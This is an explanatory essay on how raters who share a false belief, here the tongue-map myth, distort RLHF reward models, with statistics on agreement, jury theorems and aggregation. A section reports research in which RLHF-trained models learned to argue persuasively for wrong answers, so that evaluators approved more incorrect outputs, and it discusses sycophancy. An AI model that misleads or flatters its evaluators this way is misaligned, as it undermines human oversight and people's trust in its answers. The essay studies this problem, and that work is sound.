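# The limits of human feedback when raters share a false belief

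## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. These people, called raters, compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Developers adopted RLHF because people can recognise helpfulness or tact far more easily than anyone can write a formula for it. Ratings can also reward accuracy, because raters will usually mark down an answer that gets the facts wrong, provided they know the facts.

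Sometimes raters do not know the relevant facts, and sometimes they are all wrong in the same way. A shared falsehood is a false claim that most or all raters in a group believe. Raters who believe one will mark down the accurate answer in good faith, and their ratings will look as consistent as any others. The amount of harm depends on how later training steps use those ratings and on what the model had learned before any rater saw its answers.

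### The tongue map

Suppose a user asks a language model where on the tongue people taste things. The correct answer, T, is that the tongue can detect every basic taste wherever it has taste buds, with modest differences in sensitivity from place to place. The false answer, F, is the tongue map familiar from school biology, in which the tongue detects each basic taste only in that taste's own zone, with sweet at the tip, bitter at the back, and salt and sour along the sides.

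The last clause of T is there because a weaker version of the map is true. Spence (2022), in *The tongue map and the spatial modulation of taste perception*, reviews the evidence on both. Receptors for all five basic tastes (the four above plus umami, the savoury one) are spread across the surface of the tongue, not sorted into neat zones. Thresholds, the lowest concentrations a person can taste, do vary with location, but only slightly and not always in the direction the map predicts. In experiments that Virginia Collings published in 1974, people detected sweetness at lower concentrations on the front of the tongue than on the side, which fits the map. But they also detected bitterness at lower concentrations on the front than on the large papillae at the back, where the map puts bitterness. In *Regional Variation of Bitter Taste and Aftertaste in Humans*, Higgins and Hayes (2019) had 63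 people swish three bitter solutions around the mouth and rate the intensity in each region. Two tasted stronger on the middle and back of the tongue. The third, quinine, showed no significant difference between front, middle and back. These are all differences of degree, so they don't support the word "only" in F.

An 1890 journal note, *The Tongue*, put acid tastes at the tip of the tongue and rich, fatty flavours at the back. The modern taste map goes back to D. P. Hänig, who measured thresholds around the edge of the tongue in 1901 and found small variations. In 1942 the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring replotted Hänig's results in a history of the field, on a scale that didn't show how small the variations were. A 1952 *Scientific American* article printed a tongue diagram without references, and textbooks followed. Accounts of Boring's mistake differ. Oxford University Press' *Scientific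 Urban Legend*, an essay that accompanies a perception textbook, attributes it to the units of concentration. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Classical Blunders*, the taste researcher Linda Bartoshuk suspects that Boring's German was at fault.

Bartoshuk also describes visiting schools where children had just tried to map their own tongues. Their results contradicted the textbook, but the children told her that they must have done something wrong.

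In one hypothetical case, 90 of 100 raters prefer F to T. In another, all 100 do. In both cases, F and T match in length, tone and clarity, and differ only in the claim they make. These figures are invented, but educated people sometimes do agree this widely. *Neuromyths in Education* reported that 93% of British teachers and 96% of Dutch teachers surveyed endorsed the myth that people learn better when they receive information in their preferred "learning style". The unanimous case gives undisputed data, meaning training data in which no rating or text contradicts F's claim. In the 90-rater case, ten ratings do contradict it, but a developer can't tell from the data whether those ten raters knew the physiology or clicked the wrong button.

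### What the model knows beforehand

Before any rater takes part, developers train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions, but it has learned a great deal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then went on to John McCain, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Tuning made the answer far better, but the base model had already learned the name.

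A base model's prior knowledge of a claim is what it already represents about the claim before it is trained on feedback. Its prior knowledge of the tongue map is probably mixed, because the kind of text models learn from includes both books that print the map and articles that debunk it.

Researchers disagree about how far later training can change such knowledge. According to the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", a model gains almost all its knowledge from text, and tuning only selects a format for conversation. If that were right, mistaken raters could change a model's answers with little effect on its knowledge. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is too strong, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores on a range of reasoning tests, but accepts that light tuning mostly draws out what the model has already learned.

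### What a comparison reports

To collect ratings, developers have a model produce two answers to the same prompt, show both to a rater, and ask which is better. Many interfaces also let the rater indicate how strongly they prefer it, for example on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to which answer won before training. The dataset also leaves out the rater's reason, so a vote for an answer because the rater thinks it is true is recorded the same way as a vote for it because it reads well.

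Raters can judge an answer only against their beliefs about the world. The facts about taste receptors can influence a rating only if somebody measured them, somebody wrote them up, and the rater either had read an accurate account or looked one up while rating. If any of these steps fails, or a textbook gives a different account, the rater still has a belief and still gives a rating. The rating also depends on more than belief about the facts, because "better" covers tone, clarity, safety and effort too. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the other one, and both may be wrong.

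Liking and belief can each favour a false answer, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) separates the two. The paper studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a mistaken belief that the user has voiced or implied. A rater may favour the agreeable answer because it feels supportive, even while knowing it is wrong. Or the rater may share the user's misconception and pick the answer that matches it, which the paper calls self-agreement. A shared falsehood affects ratings through self-agreement, even when the user is not mistaken. If someone asks a neutral question about taste, raters who learned the map at school will still choose F. Asking raters which answer is more accurate would reduce the influence of liking but not of the belief.

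Not all training of this kind relies on human opinion. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of today's post-training (everything developers do to a model after the initial training on text), alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result. Shapira and colleagues observe that if a unit test or a proof checker rewards the wrong thing, somebody has specified it badly, whereas a reward learned from preferences is supposed to reflect those preferences, including their errors. Unit tests can't check claims about the tongue. Developers also use ratings from other AI models, and Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI ratings in the latest models is unknown.

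### Random error and shared error

Raters also make mistakes. Developers can reduce random error by collecting more ratings, because mistakes that raters make independently of one another average out. This doesn't correct shared error, which occurs when raters make the same mistake for a common reason.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives a finer breakdown. It treats a label as a measurement, the true value plus an error, and splits the error by source. Some of the error is situational and random, as when a tired annotator accepts on one day that Venus is closer to the Sun than the Earth is and denies it on another. Some is personal, as when an annotator without medical knowledge gets a claim about vitamin D wrong every time. The rest comes from the item, and annotators tend to share it. Personal errors cancel out if the annotators lean in different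 directions, but not if a company recruits people who all had the same biology lessons.

The tongue map does not quite fit this scheme. Chew and colleagues attribute item-level error to ambiguity or difficulty, but a question about the tongue map is unambiguous, and someone who believes in the map would not find it difficult.

Suppose 100 raters all know the truth about taste, but each independently chooses the wrong answer one time in ten. About 90 will choose T, with a standard deviation of 3. With 10,000 such raters, about 90% will choose T, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Suppose instead that nine in ten people in the rater pool believe the map and vote accordingly. With 10,000 raters, about 90% will choose F, with the same standard deviation. The extra ratings give a more precise estimate of what raters prefer, but no form of averaging, including majority voting,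 can turn that into an estimate of where the taste receptors are.

### From comparisons to a tuned model

Raters can compare only so many answers, and training requires scores for far more. Developers therefore train a reward model: a model that learns from ratings to predict which answer raters would prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number r. The usual link between those numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

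P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any difference in score into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted win probabilities match the win rates in the human data, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains for the same method in image generators. In the 90-rater case F wins 90% of the time, so σ(r(F) − r(T)) = 0.9 and r(F) − r(T) = ln 9, or about 2.2. This difference is the reward gap, the average score of answers asserting the false claim minus that of answers correcting it. In the unanimous case F wins every time. A gap of 4.6 gives 99% and a gap of 6.9 gives 99.9%, but no finite gap gives exactly 100%, so the size of the gap depends on whatever stops it from growing.

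The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to both changes no prediction, so no point on the scale marks an answer as true, or even as good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device", and says its score stands for whatever aspects of the answer the annotator was using. Here, 90 of the raters were using agreement with a map they learned at school.

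The last step trains the policy, the model that answers users. It starts from the base model, usually after some practice at imitating good answers. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this process finds answers that score well for bad reasons, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. In the version that Shapira and colleagues use, training maximises

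average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ base model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from the base model's. The number β is the optimisation strength, and a larger β lets training move the policy further towards high reward. (Lambert's textbook multiplies the penalty by β instead of dividing by it, so a larger β there keeps the policy closer to the base model. Both conventions are common.) In the ideal case, the tuned policy is the base model with its answers reweighted towards higher reward. The base model's knowledge of taste enters this objective only through the penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from the answers the base model would have given. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, but they still learn from the raters'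 choices.

### Scores, answers and internal representations

A falsehood that raters share can change what the reward model scores highly, what the policy tells users, and whether the policy's internal activity represents the claim as true or false. People often describe all three as what a model "learned", but one can change without the others.

The clearest example is best-of-N, a technique that involves no training of the policy. The developer draws N answers from a model and shows the user the one that a reward model scores highest. Shapira and colleagues analyse it alongside ordinary RLHF. If a model asserts the tongue map in one answer out of five, and the reward model always scores those answers above accurate ones, then with N = 8 the user will see an answer that asserts the map 83% of the time. The underlying model's weights haven't changed, so neither has whatever it represented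 about taste receptors.

Conversely, the reward model may clearly favour F while a policy trained with a small β still gives T. When training does change the policy's weights, it is harder to tell from the policy's answers what has changed. A policy that now always answers F may have come to represent the map as true, or it may represent the map as false but as what to tell people who ask about taste, and the user would get the same answer either way.

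## Collecting the ratings: how raters come to share an error and why routine checks miss it

Ninety raters who prefer F may all have learned the tongue map at school. Or they may have followed the same faulty instructions, run out of time and picked whatever sounded most like a textbook, or believed a persuasive argument in the model's answer. The votes would look the same in each case, and so would the reward model. The person collecting the ratings still needs to know the cause, because better instructions would fix an error caused by the old instructions but not one learned at school.

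### Popular misconceptions

Raters bring popular misconceptions to the job. The best-known list of examples is TruthfulQA, a test for language models that Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021. It has 817 questions, on subjects including health, law and finance, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common false belief. The test is old for the field, but its questions still point to claims that a whole pool of raters could get wrong in the same way.

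Ratings based on a shared misconception look the same as ratings based on knowledge. Raters who believe the map choose F when they first see the question, when they see it again a month later, and when someone rewords it. A pattern would appear only if some raters had a different education. Votes for T might then cluster among nurses, for example, but the collector could notice this only after recording who cast each vote and what they had studied.

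Raters can also share a general tendency to believe what they read. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes an exploratory study in which crowd workers systematically overestimated how truthful statements were. If raters scored F and T separately, this tendency would raise both scores. Comparing the two answers side by side largely cancels that effect, but it does not correct raters' belief in the map.

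### Instructions, interfaces and working conditions

The task itself can introduce an error. Suppose the guidelines include a worked example that marks the tongue map as correct. A rater who knows better may still choose F because they assume the guidelines define the right answer. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, describes workers who suppress their own views and guess "what the requester wants" because they could lose pay. The review deals mostly with subjective labels such as toxicity, but the same fear could affect answers to factual questions.

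Many collectors now have a model propose a label and ask a person to check it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested this with 2,784 people, who each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. The researchers wrote a figure for each table, attributed it to an AI, and asked participants whether it was right. Participants rejected fewer figures if they had to enter a correction each time. People with favourable attitudes to AI let more errors through. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between annotators may overstate quality when they have all seen the same suggestion. If a model suggests F to 100 raters, some of them will agree with one another because they accepted its suggestion.

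Errors of this kind start when the guidelines or the screen change, and raters who see a different version don't make them. A collector can test for them by showing a random half of the raters the question without the worked example or the suggestion. If 90% choose F with the suggestion and 60% choose it without, the suggestion raised F's share by 30 percentage points.

Working conditions may also lead raters to share an error. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could push many raters' preferences in the same direction, and that checks based on agreement would not remove the shift. They offer a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data. If they are right, preferences should drift as conditions change, and a collector who keeps timestamps could look for the drift.

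### Too little knowledge or time

Raters who don't know the answer may guess. Guessing produces random errors, so the guesses would split about evenly between F and T, and the same rater would often answer differently the second time. The errors become shared when raters who don't know the answer all rely on the same cue. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several language models over three rounds. The evaluators often conflated criteria such as correctness and relevance, and they relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser.

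If F were the more polished answer, raters who knew nothing about taste would tend to choose it, and their preferences would follow polish on unrelated questions too. A collector could give T the better prose and see whether the votes move. (F and T match in length, tone and clarity in the running example, so style can't explain those 90 votes.)

Most raters can be wrong because they lack knowledge, even when no popular myth is involved. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the annotation rules, so most of them approved a wrong figure. On another table, the suggested figure was right, but seeing why took some knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21% accepted it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants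 did not improve accuracy, which suggests that lack of effort was not the main problem, although the bonus was small. The experiment used only ten tables, so we can't infer from these percentages how common such items are.

### Answers tuned to persuade

A model trained to win approval may learn to argue well for whatever it says, and the same argument can then mislead every rater who reads it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to show that ordinary training has this effect. In one task, QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, APPS, it wrote a program to solve a problem. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, with three minutes for each QuALITY answer and ten for each program.

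After RLHF, people approved more of the outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The false positive rate, which is how often people approved a wrong output, rose in all three set-ups. On QuALITY it rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model trained for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on general preferences. On APPS it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The paper's abstract gives the increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but these are percentage points, and the relative increase is about 60% on both tasks. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators got worse, depending on the set-up, so the result can't be due to a few gullible people.

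Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the QuALITY reward models were never given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. During training, the policy was given only the start of each passage, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to settle the question in 86–88% of cases. On APPS, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators also work with incomplete information. The original paper does not mention this.

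Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups, QuALITY with the general reward model. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer base model and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they restored the missing-information problems but kept their other changes, accuracy dropped back to near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Missing information therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, but the older model or the original prompt must also have contributed to the original result.

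The re-analysis did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people approved more wrong outputs from these particular models still stands. It undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models, and these figures can't show how large the effect is in normal practice. But the flaw makes the experiment a fair analogy for the tongue map, because a reward model that isn't given the passage can't reward an answer for being right, and neither can one trained on the votes of people who don't know the physiology.

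If the model's arguments were persuading raters, then as developers updated the model and collected new ratings, raters would start approving wrong answers to questions they used to judge correctly. They would judge more accurately if they saw only the claim, without the argument. If raters already shared a misconception, they would make the error from the first round, with or without the argument.

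### Removing inconsistent raters

Collectors often respond to doubtful ratings by removing the raters they trust least. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that much can depend on which raters are removed. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and counted a rater as inconsistent if that rater's scores varied about as much within themes as in random sets of the same rater's scores.

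The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. In an appendix, they describe a simulation with panels of five raters in which the verdict flipped on 17 prompts, but they do not explain how the 18.6% relates to that count.

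These judgements of harm cannot be checked against a measured fact, so a changed verdict is not necessarily more accurate. The consistency measure is also open to question, since a rater who sees a real difference between a mild and a severe prompt on the same theme will look inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filter would produce a better reward model. They do show that removing raters can shift the majority in one direction, which random error would not do.

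Asking the same rater the same question twice tests consistency more directly. In another dataset, PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who had rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. On a question of fact, a retest will expose many people who guess, but someone who firmly believes the tongue map will pass every time. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a rater can apply an odd reading of the criteria with perfect consistency.

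Suppose six of the ten raters who chose T know the physiology, and the other four believe the map but clicked the wrong button. When asked again, those four choose F. If the collector drops everyone who changed their answer, 90 votes for F and six for T remain, and F's share rises from 90% to 94%. This is a better estimate of what the raters believe, because 94 of the 100 believe the map. The collector also learns from the retest that six people chose T twice. They probably didn't misclick both times, so the collector has a reason to look the question up.

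### Three routine checks on the tongue map

**Inter-rater agreement.** The simplest agreement statistic is the share of rater pairs who gave the same answer. With 90 votes for F and ten for T, 4,050 of the 4,950 possible pairs agree, or 82%. Fleiss' kappa adjusts this for chance, so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Take a batch of comparisons that all split 90 to 10, with the favoured answer appearing first half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and

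kappa = (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64.

Neither figure would change if 90 raters had chosen T and ten had chosen F, because the formulas use only the sizes of the two groups, not which group is right. In the unanimous case, both statistics reach their maximum.

Collectors mix in gold questions, whose answers they already know, and drop raters who miss too many. But the people who write the answer key may share the raters' false belief. If three people from the same population as the raters settle each answer by majority vote, and each has a 90% chance of believing the map, they will mark F as correct 97% of the time.

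One wrong entry in the answer key rarely matters, because raters can miss a question and still pass, but several wrong entries can exclude raters who are right. Suppose there are 20 gold questions with a pass mark of 80%, and the key repeats a popular misconception on five of them. A rater who holds all five misconceptions can score 100%, while a rater who knows the truth about all five can score at most 75%, so the collector drops them. Beck and colleagues had correct answers from experts rather than from other crowd workers, so they could see that most of their participants were wrong on some tables.

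**Removing raters who disagree with the majority.** Suppose each of the 100 raters judges 50 comparisons, ten of which depend on popular misconceptions. Ten raters know that all ten misconceptions are false, and the other 90 believe all of them. On the remaining 40 comparisons, each rater sides with the majority 95% of the time. The 90 believers then side with the majority on about 48 of the 50 comparisons, or 96%. The ten informed raters do so on about 38, or 76%, and can't exceed 40, or 80%. A collector who removes everyone below 85% will remove all ten informed raters and almost certainly nobody else.

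The tongue question now has 90 votes for F and none for T. The collector has removed the disagreement from the data, though no rater has changed their mind. The table compares this rule with the retest, each applied to the same 100 raters. The reward gap is what the Bradley–Terry formula would give for the remaining votes.

| Raters kept | Votes for F | Votes for T | Share for F | Pairs that agree | Reward gap |
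|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 90 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 2.2 |
| Those who gave the same answer twice | 90 | 6 | 94% | 88% | 2.7 |
| Those who usually side with the majority | 90 | 0 | 100% | 100% | No finite value |

A collector who checked only agreement between raters would think that the data had improved. Munir and colleagues criticize agreement statistics in general because the way to get a high score is to eliminate the people or labels that diverge. They want to keep dissent because several views of a subjective question can be legitimate. That argument doesn't apply to the location of taste receptors, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Dissent about a fact is worth keeping because the dissenters may be right, and once their votes are removed, nothing in the ratings indicates that the question needs checking.

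The rule does less damage if knowledge is scattered among the raters. If a different ten raters knew the truth about each misconception, each rater would dissent on only one of the ten and would easily stay above 85%. But according to Ghafouri and colleagues, it is also current practice to train reward models to predict the majority label and to filter out or downweight items with high disagreement. Keeping only the majority label discards the ten votes for T on the tongue question, no matter who cast them.

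### What the collector can decide

Collectors can preserve more of this information by changing what they ask raters and what they store. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking for separate ratings of qualities such as accuracy, completeness and clarity, which would keep judgements of the facts apart from judgements of the prose.

A "don't know" option keeps some guesses out of the data, but it doesn't change the answers of raters who feel sure. Suppose 30 of the 90 raters who chose F only faintly remember a diagram and would rather abstain. That leaves 60 votes for F, ten for T and 30 abstentions. F still wins 86% of the votes cast, but so many abstentions on a simple question would give the collector a reason to check it. Ghafouri and colleagues advise tracking how often raters use the option and never penalising them for it.

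Confidence ratings can also miss shared errors. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators how confident they were that each output was correct, and after RLHF, evaluators gave more of the wrong QuALITY answers a rating of 100%. Giving confident votes more weight would have increased the influence of those errors. The payment scheme discouraged evaluators from answering 50%, so these ratings are not true probabilities. Confidence ratings can help collectors set guesses aside, but they don't distinguish firmly held false beliefs from knowledge.

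A short written reason is more informative. A rater who writes "I read that all taste buds detect all tastes" clearly didn't misclick. The collector should ask everyone for a reason, including raters who choose the expected answer. If only votes for T required an explanation, some raters would choose F to save time. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study rejected fewer suggestions when rejecting one meant extra typing.

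Finally, the collector can keep every individual vote, along with the rater's identifier, the time and the version of the instructions. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the RLHF datasets open to researchers often include timestamps but identify raters less reliably and often lack detailed records of who did which tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the questions would add only $250 to a $5,000 job.

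With these records, a collector in the 90-rater case can find the ten dissenters, see whether they also dissent on other popular misconceptions, and ask them what they know. In the unanimous case there are no dissenters, but the written reasons may still help. If all 100 raters say they remember the diagram from school, the collector knows that their votes come from a single source and are much weaker evidence than 100 people checking the claim separately.

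## Combining the ratings: what agreement can establish

The usual argument for trusting a majority depends on its members having reached their answers more or less independently, and the votes alone usually don't show whether they did.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

That argument dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement. A group votes on two answers, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability p of being right, p is greater than one half, and whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. As the group grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and the probability approaches 1. (Group sizes are odd, to avoid ties.)

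If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority worse:

| Voters | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

As votes accumulate, the share of correct votes settles near p, the probability that a single rater is correct, so the majority in a large group is almost always right if p is above one half and wrong if p is below it. If 90% of raters believe the tongue map, p is 0.1 on that question, and 101 raters will almost never produce a correct majority.

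A developer doesn't know p for a single question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the raters' average accuracy over many questions can't replace it. Over all questions, raters may be right 90% of the time, but their errors are not independent because they have common causes, such as schooling. The errors become independent only if we hold those causes fixed, for example by looking only at questions on which the school textbook is wrong, and on those questions the raters are mostly wrong too. The theorem assumes that raters' errors are independent and that each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, and real groups rarely satisfy both assumptions for the same set of questions.

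Dietrich and List (2004) showed, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, that as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If a textbook is right on 95% of the points it covers, a very large panel of careful readers will be right on about 95% of them, and adding more readers won't correct the rest.

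### How many independent raters a crowd is worth

A standard formula converts a group of correlated raters into an equivalent number of independent ones. Let ρ be the correlation between any two raters' being right. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. A single vote has variance p(1 − p). The average of n votes has variance

p(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n,

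while the average of m independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 100 raters at ρ = 0.3, m is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. For 10,000 raters it is still about 3.3, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same ceiling. In its example, the vote share of a thousand-member committee with a correlation of 0.1 is about as steady as that of ten independent voters.

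The effective number measures how much the vote share varies from question to question, not how often the majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) makes this point with voters who sometimes copy. Suppose 101 raters, each right with probability p = 0.6, all copy one person's vote on 30% of questions and vote independently on the rest. The correlation between their votes is 0.3, so their effective number is about three. A majority of three independent voters would be right 65% of the time. The majority of the 101 raters is right on 60% of the copied questions and 98% of the others, or 87% overall.

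The formula can also give the same result for two pools of raters whose majorities are wrong at very different rates. Suppose raters in one pool are right 100% of the time on half the questions and 60% of the time on the other half. Raters in another pool are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the remaining fifth. Both pools average 80% accuracy and have ρ = 0.25, so 100 raters from either count as about 3.9 independent raters. But the majority in a large group from the first pool is right on almost every question, while the majority in a large group from the second is wrong on almost all of that fifth. According to *Odds Law*, the majority's error rate in a very large group approaches the probability that common influences push individual accuracy below one half. A developer needs to know how often that happens and on which topics, but can't learn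 either from ρ.

### Why votes alone can't identify the truth

The 90 votes for F could mean that F is true and each rater has a 90% chance of recognising this, or that F is false and each rater has a 90% chance of believing it. Under either explanation, the probability of getting exactly 90 votes for F is 13%. The two explanations also give the same probability for every other possible count, and this would still be the case with a million raters.

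Evidence favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Here the votes are equally likely under both, so they do not change the odds. Statisticians say that the truth is unidentifiable from these data. This is true even when the vote is unanimous, since 100 votes for F could come from 100 people who know the answer or 100 who share the misconception.

Asking raters for their exact degree of belief would not solve the problem. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, cite their earlier proof that such reports can leave the truth undetermined even when respondents are perfectly rational. In their example, two possible states of the world, A and B, start out equally likely. In state A, 80% of people see a certain piece of evidence, and in state B, 70% do. Anyone who sees it should conclude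 that A is slightly more likely (about 53%) and vote for A. A therefore wins a large majority whether or not it is true. Someone who knew both percentages could tell the states apart by checking whether A's share was nearer 80% or 70%. The votes don't provide both percentages, because they don't show how people would have voted if the other answer had been true.

### Estimating each rater's accuracy

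Developers can do better than a simple majority by giving reliable raters more weight. The classic method, the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, estimates the correct labels and each rater's error rates together (as summarised in *JABER*, Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026). The usual procedure takes the majority answers as provisional truth and measures how often each rater matches them. It then recomputes the answers, giving more weight to raters who matched more often, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

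The earlier batch of 50 comparisons, ten of which depend on popular misconceptions, shows how this can go wrong, assuming the majority is right on the other 40. The model starts from the majority answers, so it estimates each rater's accuracy by how often they agree with the majority. This gives 96% for the 90 believers and 76% for the ten informed raters, when the believers are actually right 76% of the time and the informed raters 96%.

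In a simple version of the model, each rater has a single accuracy a, and their vote has weight ln(a/(1 − a)). A believer's vote therefore has a weight of 3.2, and an informed rater's vote has a weight of 1.2. On the tongue question, the weighted votes favour F by odds of about 10^119 to 1. Recomputing changes none of the answers, so the procedure stops.

*Machine Truth Serum* (Luo and Liu, 2019) observes that inference methods of this type mostly start from majority answers and rely on the majority being right. They need an assumption of this kind because the data alone cannot show which answers are correct. If we swap every correct answer for the wrong one and change every accuracy a to 1 − a, the model gives the data the same probability. To choose between the two versions, we have to assume that raters are better than chance.

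Here the believers are better than chance, at 76% overall, but the model still gets all ten misconceptions wrong. To prevent this, the believers would have to be better than chance on each type of question. A more elaborate model could detect two camps, because the same ten people dissent together on the same ten comparisons, but it couldn't determine which camp was right.

### Knowing where raters are unreliable

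Suppose the developer did have a list of the topics on which raters are unreliable. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, argues that such a list would be enough. In its setting, a fraction α of prompts are hard, and on these the labels lean by an amount ε away from an even split. There are two possible worlds with opposite correct answers on the hard prompts. Given an oracle that flags hard prompts, the paper claims that a learner can bring its expected loss down to η with at most

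(1/(2αε²)) × ln(γ/η)

queries, where γ is the loss from acting as if in the wrong world. The learner asks raters about flagged prompts and uses the majority to work out which world it is in.

This doesn't work in the paper's own example with two possible actions. Applied to the tongue map with ε = 0.4, the example has two possible worlds. In one, F is the better answer and raters choose it 90% of the time, while in the other, T is better but raters choose it only 10% of the time. Raters therefore choose F 90% of the time in both, so no number of queries can distinguish the worlds, with or without the oracle. This happens because the example reverses both the correct answer and the direction of the raters' bias between the worlds, and the two reversals cancel. The paper's lower bound on the loss without an oracle is valid but too optimistic, because it shrinks as queries accumulate and the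 real loss doesn't.

A flag would be more useful if it showed that raters were wrong more often than right on a topic, because the developer could then reverse the majority to get the correct answer. But somebody would first have to check enough of the topic against something other than the ratings. The developer can use a flag that only marks a topic as unreliable to decide which questions to look up.

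### When agreement should overrule prior knowledge

Votes can still settle a question when the developer brings other information to them. The base model may already represent T as more likely than F, and the developer may have some idea how often raters are wrong together. Bayes' rule combines the two. After a unanimous vote for F,

new odds of T = old odds of T × P(all choose F if F is false) / P(all choose F if F is true).

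Let s be the first of those probabilities, the probability that the raters would all assert F even if F were false. The second can't be greater than 1, so unanimity multiplies the odds in favour of F by at most 1/s, however many raters there are.

Suppose the base model gives T a prior probability of 95%, or odds of 19:1. If s = 0.1, the odds of T after a unanimous vote for F are at least 1.9:1, so T is still more likely than F. If s = 0.01, they may fall to 0.19:1, which is about 5:1 in favour of F. When s is above 1/19, or about 5%, even a unanimous vote shouldn't override the model's prior. The table gives the lowest probability that T can have after such a vote.

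| Prior confidence in T | s = 0.1 | s = 0.01 | s = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (4:1) | 29% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 95% (19:1) | 66% | 16% | 2% |
| 99% (99:1) | 91% | 50% | 9% |

The same limit applies to the 90-rater case if s is the probability that a misconception has spread to 90% of the pool. A reliable pool and a misled pool are equally likely to produce exactly 90 votes for F, so these votes favour F by a factor of at most about 1/s.

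Croatia replaced the kuna with the euro at the start of 2023. Suppose a base model trained mostly on older text gives odds of 19:1 that Croatians pay in kuna, while 100 raters living in Croatia all say they pay in euros. Each of them handles the money, so they would be very unlikely to all say this if it were false. If s = 0.001, the odds of the kuna fall to 0.019:1, or about 53:1 in favour of the euro, and the developer should train the model to give the raters' answer. In Dietrich and List's terms, these votes have the currency itself in common, whereas the votes for the tongue map have a textbook in common.

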